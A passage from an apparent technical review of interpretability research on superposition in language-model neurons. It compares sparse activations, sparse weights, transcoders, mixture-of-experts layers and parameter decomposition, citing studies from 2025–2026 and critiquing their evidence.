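This preference depends on how we score the predictions. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. With squared error, the loss would be 1 − m/n however the features were divided, or 0.9 in both cases. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model, because training on cross-entropy will generally favor representing more features ambiguously over fewer clearly.

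The calculation supports only the narrower conclusion that sparse activations fail here because the layer has too few neurons. With 100 neurons for 100 features, every feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. A fair test therefore has to make layers wide as well as sparse.

### Separating width from sparsity

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, varied width and sparsity separately in eight-layer transformers that predict the text of chess games. In chess, researchers can list properties of the board and check which neurons track them. For each property, the team found the neuron in one layer that detected it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores.

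Widening the MLP layers raised the score, which reached 0.53 with 8,192 neurons per layer. By comparison, a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream of a model with 2,048 neurons per layer scored 0.45. Sparser activations usually raised the score too, especially in larger models, though the sparsest setting wasn't always the best. But the score counts only the best neuron for each property, so a wider layer can score higher because it has more chances to contain a good detector, even if most of its neurons are as mixed as before.

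Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, rated randomly chosen neurons instead. They trained 35 five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The residual stream had 256 dimensions, and the MLP layers had between 256 and 16,384 neurons. In the sparse models, each layer computed

y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They trained models with K equal to 8, 16, 32 and 64, and models with no limit, at each of seven widths. Wider layers and more active neurons both lowered the loss. According to a formula they fitted to the results, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

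For detailed study, they chose the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, in which about one neuron in a thousand is active on each token. At twice that width, 22.9% of the neurons were almost never active, compared with 3.5% in the chosen model. To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4o-mini the text that most activated a neuron and asked for a description. GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron (half did). The table gives its average accuracy for 100 neurons from each model. Guessing would give 0.5.

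| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making the dense model eight times wider raised accuracy by 0.06, but the intervals overlap. Limiting the number of active neurons at that width raised it by another 0.20. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a specific concept for each. For example, one responds to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises.

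The test somewhat favors the sparse model because it measures only whether a neuron is active. TopK removes a neuron's weak activations on most tokens, while a dense neuron might respond strongly to one thing and weakly to many others. Some mixing may remain in the sparse model at low activations. For example, one neuron responds to the dash or colon before a surprise ("she saw something strange"), but its examples at a tenth of its maximum activation include ordinary uses of "that" and "it".

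The gap is still large, and it's the clearest evidence so far that sparsity reduces mixing in a model trained on text. It doesn't show that sparsity would help in a narrow layer, because Korznikov and colleagues reported this score for only one of the sparse models. We have no result for a layer with few neurons and few of them active, where the argument about cross-entropy predicts mixing. Children's stories also contain far fewer topics than the web text that Bricken and colleagues used, so 8,192 neurons can cover a larger share of them.

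### Sparsity by routing

A mixture of experts is a common way to make a layer both wide and sparse. The layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in the experts are significantly less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. A likely reason is that each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons have fewer features to respond to.

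The benefit may not carry over to the layer's output. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared 19-layer models trained on 10 billion tokens with roughly equal computation per token. A language model described each coordinate of a layer's output from some examples, and the score measured how much better that description fitted new examples than another coordinate's description did. The standard mixture of experts scored 0.268, lower than the dense model's 0.375. A version that gave each of 768 experts its own output coordinate, so that no two wrote to the same one, scored 0.523.

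These coordinates belong to the residual stream, not to the neurons. A standard expert can write in any direction, so its features are unlikely to line up with the output coordinates, however clear its own neurons are. The result doesn't contradict the finding about neurons, but it does suggest that sparse activity makes a set of axes readable only if something also ties the features to those axes, as TopK does for neurons.

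### Recovering neurons that researchers already know

The sparse model has another use. Its layer output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, so researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. Korznikov and colleagues compared an autoencoder with a transcoder, which imitates the whole layer instead of rewriting its activations. A transcoder reads the layer's input x and predicts its output y:

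ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to trace computations through MLP layers. An autoencoder's latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it's hard to work out which earlier features caused it to activate. Each transcoder latent, much like a neuron, reads one direction from the layer's input and writes another to the layer's output.

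Both methods had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time (K = 8), matching the layer. Both were trained to produce the layer's output, whereas Bricken and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the neuron activations. The autoencoder received the layer's output as its input, while the transcoder had to predict it. The transcoder's squared error was nevertheless about a quarter of the autoencoder's. For each neuron, the researchers found the latent whose output direction was closest to the neuron's own. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with K = 4 and K = 16, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

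Neither result is close to full recovery. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 is about 62 degrees. By chance, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. The conditions were unusually favorable, because the number of latents and the number active at once were exactly right. The autoencoder reproduced the output with less than 4% error but still got most of the directions substantially wrong, much as autoencoders had missed most of the features in artificial data.

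The transcoder has an advantage here because its form resembles that of the layer it imitates. An ordinary dense layer may have no such sparse list to recover. Accurate imitation can mislead in other ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a variant that spans several layers, using a toy model with a known solution. The variant could produce the right outputs while replacing a calculation that took several steps with a sum of one-step calculations.

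### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test whether compression produces mixed neurons. The teacher was one of its MLP layers, with 8,192 neurons. The student was a dense layer with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. They trained the student for 50,000 steps to reproduce the teacher's outputs from the same inputs. The student's final squared error was about 8% of the size of the outputs.

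To find where a teacher neuron had ended up, they took all the tokens on which it was active and calculated the average activation of every student neuron. Dividing by the total gives each student neuron's share:

a(sⱼ | tᵢ) = E[sⱼ | tᵢ active] / Σₖ E[sₖ | tᵢ active]

When the student neurons' activations were averaged over the tokens on which a typical teacher neuron was active, about 20 of the 1,024 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the reverse comparison, which averaged the teacher neurons over the tokens on which a student neuron was active, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of the total. A random baseline didn't show the same concentration.

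For example, the four teacher neurons with the largest shares in one student neuron have no obvious connection. They respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The "own" neuron makes parts of the body more likely as the next word, and the "upon" neuron makes expressions of time more likely, as in "once upon a time".

Finally, they tested whether a student neuron's weights are a blend of the weights of its teacher neurons. They averaged the teacher neurons' weight vectors in proportion to each neuron's share and compared the result with the student neuron's actual weights. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the shares. Incoming and outgoing weights gave similar results.

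The student's neurons are clearly mixed, but the figure of 150 teacher neurons per student neuron adds little to the figure of 20 student neurons per teacher neuron, because the sizes of the two layers nearly determine one from the other. If each of 8,192 teacher neurons maps to 20 of 1,024 student neurons, the average student neuron must have about 160 teacher neurons mapped to it.

Part of the weight comparison also has a simpler explanation. Before rescaling, the weighted sum of the teacher's output vectors vᵢ is just the teacher's average output when the student neuron is active:

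Σᵢ E[tᵢ | sⱼ active] vᵢ = E[y | sⱼ active]

The student neuron adds its own output vector whenever it is active, and the student reproduces y fairly well, so we would expect the neuron's vector to somewhat resemble the average output whether or not the neuron mixes features. A cosine of 0.60 also means the blend accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the student's weights. The rest may include corrections like the inhibition in the toy networks that computed absolute values, but the experiment didn't test for them.

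Korznikov and colleagues also report that teacher neurons that are often active together map to similar sets of student neurons. Using averages makes this result likely from the start, because two such teacher neurons are active on many of the same tokens. Even teacher neurons that tend not to be active together had distributions that overlapped by about 56% on average. Two random sets of 20 student neurons would overlap by only about 2%, so some student neurons are probably active on a wide range of text. Average activations don't show whether a student neuron is one of these or represents a particular feature.

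### What compression can explain

The experiment shows that compression is enough to produce mixed neurons. The student had to approximate 8,192 fairly clear neurons with only 1,024, and it did so by using the same neurons for more than one feature. This is a more realistic test than the toy models because the teacher learned its features from text instead of being given them by the researchers.

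The experiment doesn't show that neurons in ordinary models become mixed for the same reason. The student was trained to imitate a single layer by minimizing squared error, not to predict text, whereas a dense transformer learns its features and its neurons at the same time and may not learn the sparse model's features at all. Korznikov and colleagues could have looked for those features in the dense transformer with 1,024 neurons per layer, which had the same loss, but the experiment used only the student. They also didn't train a student with 8,192 neurons. If that student's neurons were still mixed, a shortage of neurons couldn't be the whole explanation.

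A shortage of neurons may not be the only reason that neurons are mixed. The dense transformer with 8,192 neurons per layer had as many neurons as the sparse model, but its interpretability score was much closer to that of the narrow dense model. If a shortage were the only cause, we would expect an eightfold increase in neurons to improve the score more.

The shortage explanation could still be right if wider models also learn more features. The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. If that ratio holds at larger widths, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons might match a sparse layer with about 65,000, and each of its neurons would represent as many features as before. This is possible, but nobody has counted the features in either model.

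The other possibility is that dense training does little to separate features even when there are enough neurons. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the amount of mixing depended on the learning rate and the starting biases, even with twice as many neurons as features. TopK directly limits how many neurons a feature can use. A layer that allows only eight active neurons couldn't fit a feature that used 20, as in the student, and each extra neuron a feature used would leave one fewer for other features. Sparsity would then reduce mixing whether the original cause was a shortage of neurons or an accident of training, so we can't infer the cause from the reduction.

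### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between neurons instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron that responds to many features usually needs weights for each of them, so limiting the weights discourages mixing. They also limited activations, but only mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

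The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with a similar loss. The circuit for closing strings includes one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

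Width helped here too, but in combination with sparsity. Making the models larger without adding nonzero weights improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller. Mild activation sparsity also helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. With sparse weights, more neurons could be active at once before they became polysemantic. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

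Small circuits are only indirect evidence of clear neurons, because the search can find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also gave the search a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about ten. In another task, the search often found a shortcut that failed on prompts where the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes these results to the search method and doesn't treat them as evidence against sparse weights. The 12-neuron circuits that Korznikov and colleagues report for their own model call for similar caution, because they also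 came from a search that set all other neurons to zero.

Looking at individual parts of the models gives better evidence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Gao and colleagues checked some of their neurons on the full range of training text, and some but not all had exactly one meaning. Concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of neurons may be useful to a model even under these limits. They also suggest that the layers may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of neurons while large autoencoders have millions of latents.

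## Which toy-model results hold in trained transformers?

The toy-model results that hold best in trained transformers concern the residual stream, where directions overlap and researchers have measured some of the interference. The evidence that MLP neurons share features for the same reason is much weaker. In November 2026, a researcher who had helped develop the theory argued that in most well-trained models they don't.

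### The transformer's bottleneck

Each part of the linear bottleneck that Elhage and colleagues studied has a rough counterpart in a transformer.

| Toy bottleneck | Transformer | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of features | Properties that the token vectors and earlier layers write into the stream | Nobody has the list |
| Narrow hidden vector | Residual stream, with 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small | Every layer reads and changes it |
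| Readout of each feature | Rows of W_in, attention matrices, final matrix | Reading and writing use separate weights |
| ReLU after the readout | Activation function in the next MLP layer, softmax at the end | An MLP layer has 3,072 readouts, not one per feature |
| Squared error on every feature | Error in predicting the next token | Only features that improve predictions matter |

The ReLU in the toy model comes after the readout, so it corresponds to the activation function of the MLP layer that reads from the residual stream. A neuron computes σ(w·x + b), which has the same form as one output of the toy model, and a negative bias keeps weak false signals from activating it. A layer of monosemantic neurons could filter 3,072 features this way, one per neuron. The toy model has an output for every feature, so it can't show what happens when features outnumber the neurons that read them.

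Attention layers have less protection against interference. The content they copy between positions passes only through matrices, so they copy false signals along with the features.

### Where the toy assumptions fail

Most of the toy experiments assumed that features were independent. Suppose a model packs two features into one dimension with weights of 1 and −1, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, packing them causes about a hundredth of the loss that dropping one would. If each is active on half the inputs where the other is active, both are active together on one input in 200, which is 50 times as often. The packing loss then rises from 0.00003 to 0.0017, about half the loss from dropping a feature. But many properties of text exclude one another, since a position holds only one token and most passages are in one language. Such features can share a dimension with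 almost no loss. Correlations therefore affect which features can share a dimension more than they affect whether any features do.

The researchers also chose the importance of each feature. In a language model, importance depends on how much the feature improves predictions, which varies with the context and with what else the model represents, so we can't calculate in advance which features should get their own neurons. The overall distribution of importance matters too. In the networks that computed absolute values, the first 20 of 100 features carried about 99% of the importance. Word frequencies fall much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/rank. If the importance of 50,000 features followed that rule, the first 3,072 would carry only about 76% of the total. Leaving out the rest would hurt performance more than it did in the toy network, so the model would benefit more from sharing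 neurons.

Most toy models have a single layer with superposition, and its errors go straight to the output. In a transformer, later layers compute with those errors and may enlarge or remove them. A layer can also erase a feature by writing its negative into the residual stream, so the stream doesn't have to hold every feature at once. Interference in the stream can look like extra computation by the neurons, as it did in the compressed-computation model that Bhagat and colleagues reanalysed.

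Finally, the toy models that produced shapes such as pentagons had to reproduce their input, so they spread features out to recover each one separately. A language model can discard features that don't help it predict the next token, or give similar directions to features that make the same tokens likely, so there's little reason to expect those shapes in one. The loss also affects whether neurons share functions. Fifty ReLU neurons shared 100 functions when trained with a fourth-power loss but not with squared error, and language models use neither loss.

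### Overlaps and scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, a regularity known as a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested whether superposition could explain this. They trained the linear bottleneck on up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others. In many runs, the frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made rare features rarer.

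Adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, made it possible to control superposition without changing the data. A model of width m represented roughly the m most frequent features with ordinary decay, but nearly all features with negative decay, which pushed the length of every feature direction towards 1.

These two kinds of model lose accuracy for different reasons. When a model represents only the m most frequent features, the loss comes from the missing ones and is about

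L ≈ (4/3)(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ)

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. If α is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When the model represents everything, the loss comes from overlaps. Squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by 13% in the model that drops features and by 50% in the one that packs them. The 1/m rule fails when frequencies fall very steeply. Above α = 1.5, the exponent in the packed models rose to about 2(α − 1), though Liu and colleagues observed this pattern and did not derive it.

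They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which converts the stream into token scores. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses to

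L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that extra width can't remove, such as the unpredictability of text. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. A similar estimate for DeepMind's Chinchilla models was 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so a model that simply dropped the rarest tokens would improve very little with width.

The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, this is 0.00130, and the lowest possible average is 0.00128. Nearly any arrangement that spreads the directions out would pass the test, whether or not training had improved it.

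The match between the loss exponents is more informative, but it doesn't identify the cause. The larger models were deeper as well as wider, and the toy model doesn't represent depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that in well-proportioned models, the losses from limited width and limited depth should fall at similar rates, but they don't have a formula for the loss from limited depth. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts 1/m because parts of the network do the same task and their independent errors average out, although they think this theory applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. The tests support the idea that the residual stream holds features in superposition, at least at the output, but they don't measure anything inside the MLP layers.

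### Weights that only interfere

A narrow residual stream also limits how precisely a model can set the connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied this in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

The simplest connections run directly from the current token to the scores for the next one. The strength of each connection is the dot product of the current token's vector and the output vector of the possible next token. There are about 16.8 million pairs of tokens, but the vectors contain only 2.1 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set each connection separately, and changing a vector to improve one connection also changes others.

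The researchers call these connections virtual weights. To include the MLP layer, they replaced its neurons with a 4,096-latent transcoder and corrected for the transcoder's errors. The model has 2.9 million parameters and 331 million virtual weights, counting the connections among tokens, positions, latents and output scores. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

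Turner and colleagues measured two things about a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, they estimate this as

effectiveness = ½w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

Here s is the strength of the weight's input, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over text. If the weight adds 1 to a token's score, the estimate is 0.08 when the token's probability is 0.2, but only 0.00005 when it is 0.0001. Even a large weight therefore has little effect on a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

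Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. If token j is not the correct next token, removing the weight changes the loss at that position by

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw)))

If token j is correct, the change is this amount plus sw. For example, if sw = 2 and pⱼ = 0.001, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0009 when token j is incorrect and raises it by about 2 when token j is correct. The weight can therefore lower the average loss even if token j is correct at only 1 in 1,000 positions, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps or harms.

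In one example, the model correctly predicted "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" was to "utions", a token that never followed "IN" in the training data. This weight could only make predictions worse, but it was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because the rest of the model lowered the score of "utions". The example is convincing because it involves two known tokens, so it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

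Large weights are misleading in some cases but not in others. The largest weights from a latent for Chinese text were to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. But the largest weights from a latent for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, were to pieces of Arabic script, and those weights were ineffective and harmful.

The researchers then removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss was 3.38.

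| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

At 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, predictions became much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and their combined benefit was about 13 times the combined harm from the harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful.

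This agrees with the toy models, in which packing was worthwhile because most of the interference did little damage. The result is less encouraging for efforts to understand a model by removing the interference and reading its weights. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about eight million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that tokens and transcoder latents aren't the simplest units for describing the model.

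Packing may not explain every harmful weight. The model trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling at the end, so longer training might have removed some of these weights. The interference here also arises in the residual stream, so it isn't evidence of superposition in the neurons.

### Do features add and scale like vectors?

The toy models and the tests on language models assume that features are directions whose effects scale and add. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples from ordinary language models. Both use steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change the text it writes.

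In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model towards four tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Changing the vector's length, but not its direction, changed which task the model performed. In the other, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. A researcher who tested the two vectors only separately would wrongly predict their combined effect.

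A layer can produce both effects even if it reads directions from the stream in the ordinary way. Suppose a vector of length α sends input to two neurons with different thresholds:

h₁ = ReLU(α − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(α − 2)

Suppose the score for task A is h₁ − 3h₂ and the score for task B is h₂. A vector of length 2 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, while a vector of length 3 in the same direction gives −1 and 1, so it favors B instead. In the experiment with sums, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 0 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, but outputs 1 when both are 1. A later layer's response to two contributions together can therefore differ from the sum of its responses to each, even though the contributions themselves always add in the residual stream.

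The main objection to these experiments is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they may not resemble anything the model uses when processing normal text. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and autoencoder latents aren't obviously more natural, and that vectors trained directly for steering work better. The reply is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to exclude the counterexamples, but it doesn't show that they are typical. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

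A direction may not have one fixed meaning. The interference calculations assume that features add together within the range of strengths that normal text produces, which researchers have to check for the features they study. If a direction steers a model as expected at one strength, that isn't enough evidence that it represents a single feature.

### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

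In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts that something like superposition compresses features in the residual stream but doesn't expect it in the neurons. The claim covers only well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. With 20 active features, the formulas for storage and computation put the typical false reading at roughly √(20/768), or 0.16, in a stream of 768 dimensions and 0.08 in a layer of 3,072 neurons. But if the errors are independent, superposition in both the stream and the neurons raises the total only to 0.18.

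Computation is noisier. Suppose a network 3,072 neurons wide uses Linsefors and Bushnaq's design to hold 2,360 small circuits with four neurons per layer. With 20 circuits active, their formula gives an error of about

√(20 × 2,360 × 4²/3,072²) = 0.28

If four layers each added an independent error of this size to the same reading, the combined error would be about 0.57, and a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would often fail.

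The figure falls to 0.06 if only one of the circuits can be active at a time. This is roughly true of two-word phrases, which Gurnee and colleagues found spread over several neurons in early layers. The noise argument is therefore good evidence against packing in every layer, but weaker evidence against packing features that are never active together or that the model uses soon after computing them.

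Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 small, the 12 MLP layers have 36,864 neurons, all writing to the same 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension before counting the token vectors and attention layers. A layer of neurons only has to hold what it computes at that depth, and it is four times as wide as the stream. This explains why superposition should appear in the stream first, but it doesn't show that the neurons have enough room. A model can still gain by sharing neurons if many useful features don't have neurons of their own.

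A model could correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. In the example above, sharing lets the network hold 2,360 circuits instead of 768, about three times as many. If every second layer had to correct errors instead of computing something new, the network would hold only about one and a half times as many, and a more complicated design might remove the remaining advantage.

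Correcting interference could take less extra computation in practice. An MLP neuron's bias and activation function already remove weak signals while the neuron does its normal work, so correction may not need separate layers. A model whose residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions also has to deal with interference whether or not its neurons share features. GPT-2 small seems to correct some errors already, but we don't know how much more interference it could handle.

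### Fewer parts than neurons

Linsefors's remaining reason comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weights of a small trained transformer into simple parts and found fewer parts in use than the model has MLP neurons. The model has 67 million parameters, four layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 GELU neurons per layer.

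Their method, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent that reads the strength of one direction, v, and writes in another, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small. We could split W_in this way neuron by neuron, with each u pointing along one neuron and v equal to that neuron's incoming weights. But the method can also find subcomponents that involve many neurons, and allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

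A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token. The method tries to make as few subcomponents important as possible, while requiring that the model's predictions stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is partly or fully switched off. Training uses some random combinations and others found by searching for those that change the predictions most.

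Testing combinations prevents the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. Without this test, a method could create a separate component for every passage of text and reproduce the model's output by switching on only the right one. Under VPD, many of the others would also be partly on, which would spoil the output. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same. The number in use therefore depends much less on the researchers' choices than the number of latents in an autoencoder does.

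Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to the method, 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. Braun and colleagues call these alive, and the table includes those in the attention layers.

| Layer | MLP neurons | Live subcomponents | Important at a typical token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
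| Total | 12,288 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Layers 0 and 3 have more live subcomponents than neurons, but the subcomponents are spread over six matrices. A neuron-by-neuron split would need 3,072 subcomponents for W_in and 3,072 for W_out. In layer 1, attention accounts for 386 of the live subcomponents, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together. If each subcomponent stood for one feature, layer 1 would have far more neurons than features.

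This is the best evidence for Linsefors's position, but the count could be too low because the live subcomponents don't fully reproduce the model's performance. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Using all the subcomponents without Δ gives 2.72, but scaling each one by its estimated importance raises the loss to 2.99, which the original model reached after only 9.4% of its training. Many rare features could account for some of the lost performance. The count also excludes subcomponents that matter on fewer than one token in a million.

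Some subcomponents seem to serve several functions. One in layer 0 responds to female names and other words about women, but also to a range of other contexts, including scientific ones. Counting it as a single feature hides this mixing.

The search for damaging combinations may also make superposition harder to find. If circuits share neurons, each unused circuit leaves a little interference, and the search can choose combinations in which these small errors add up. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that demanding complete robustness can rule out decompositions that most people would consider correct, and they describe a toy case where this happens. Their decomposition was also far from completely robust. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps.

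A small set of subcomponents can produce the right answer and still leave out most of the computation. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Keeping six subcomponents and switching off the rest raised this to 0.90, but a search that was free to set the rest could push it below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 kept it at 0.44.

It's also unclear whether this model meets Linsefors's condition of being close to full capacity. If layer 1 really uses only 462 MLP subcomponents, it may have plenty of spare capacity, and we wouldn't expect superposition there. We could then infer little from the result about a model that had run out of neurons. A low count also doesn't mean that individual neurons are readable, because a subcomponent can involve many neurons and share them with many other subcomponents. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to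 repeat the count on models of different widths trained on the same text.

### More facts than neurons

Linsefors also considers the objection that language models store more facts than they have neurons. This doesn't require superposition, because a layer doesn't need a separate feature for every fact. Suppose ten neurons each represent a country and ten each represent a kind of question, such as "capital" or "currency". The "France" neuron raises the scores of Paris, the euro and other answers about France by 1, and the "capital" neuron raises the score of every capital by 1. When both are active, Paris gets 2 and the other answers get at most 1. Twenty monosemantic neurons can store the answers to 100 questions this way. The facts are in the outgoing weights, and the answers may overlap in the residual stream, but the neurons aren't in superposition.

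Facts without such a pattern need more storage. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly, without training it. A Hebbian memory stores pairs of vectors by adding a small contribution to the weights for each pair, so that presenting one vector retrieves the other. The paper's design stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which language models came close to it. The design also works inside a transformer block.

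The logarithm appears because picking one answer out of F takes log₂ F bits. If each of the 4.7 million weights in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small held two usable bits, the layer could store about 500,000 arbitrary facts, or 160 per neuron. Most neurons would then have to contribute to many unrelated facts. This would count as superposition if the layer gave each fact its own direction that later layers could read, but not if it only produced the right answer when the subject appeared. The number of facts a model has learned isn't enough to tell which is the case.

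Some evidence from trained models fits the example with countries better than it fits arbitrary storage. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

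## Can neurons be read directly after all?

Many neurons in large language models seem readable, at least when they respond strongly. The evidence comes from studies published in 2026, which use different rules for deciding that a neuron does one thing. The choice of rule matters because some neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks looked monosemantic at high activations but were mixed at low ones.

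### Small circuits of neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers need autoencoders to trace a computation through a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

A circuit in this work is a set of neurons at particular token positions. To test one, the researchers fix every neuron outside it at its average activation. They then measure m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one:

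faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m in the full model − m with nothing working)

Completeness is calculated the same way as faithfulness, but with the circuit's neurons fixed and the rest of the model running normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is fixed. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit running and 0.2 with only the rest of the model running, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

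Earlier comparisons favored autoencoder latents, but they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, W_out h, in place of neurons. These coordinates are axes of the residual stream, so there is little reason for features to line up with them. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations h instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

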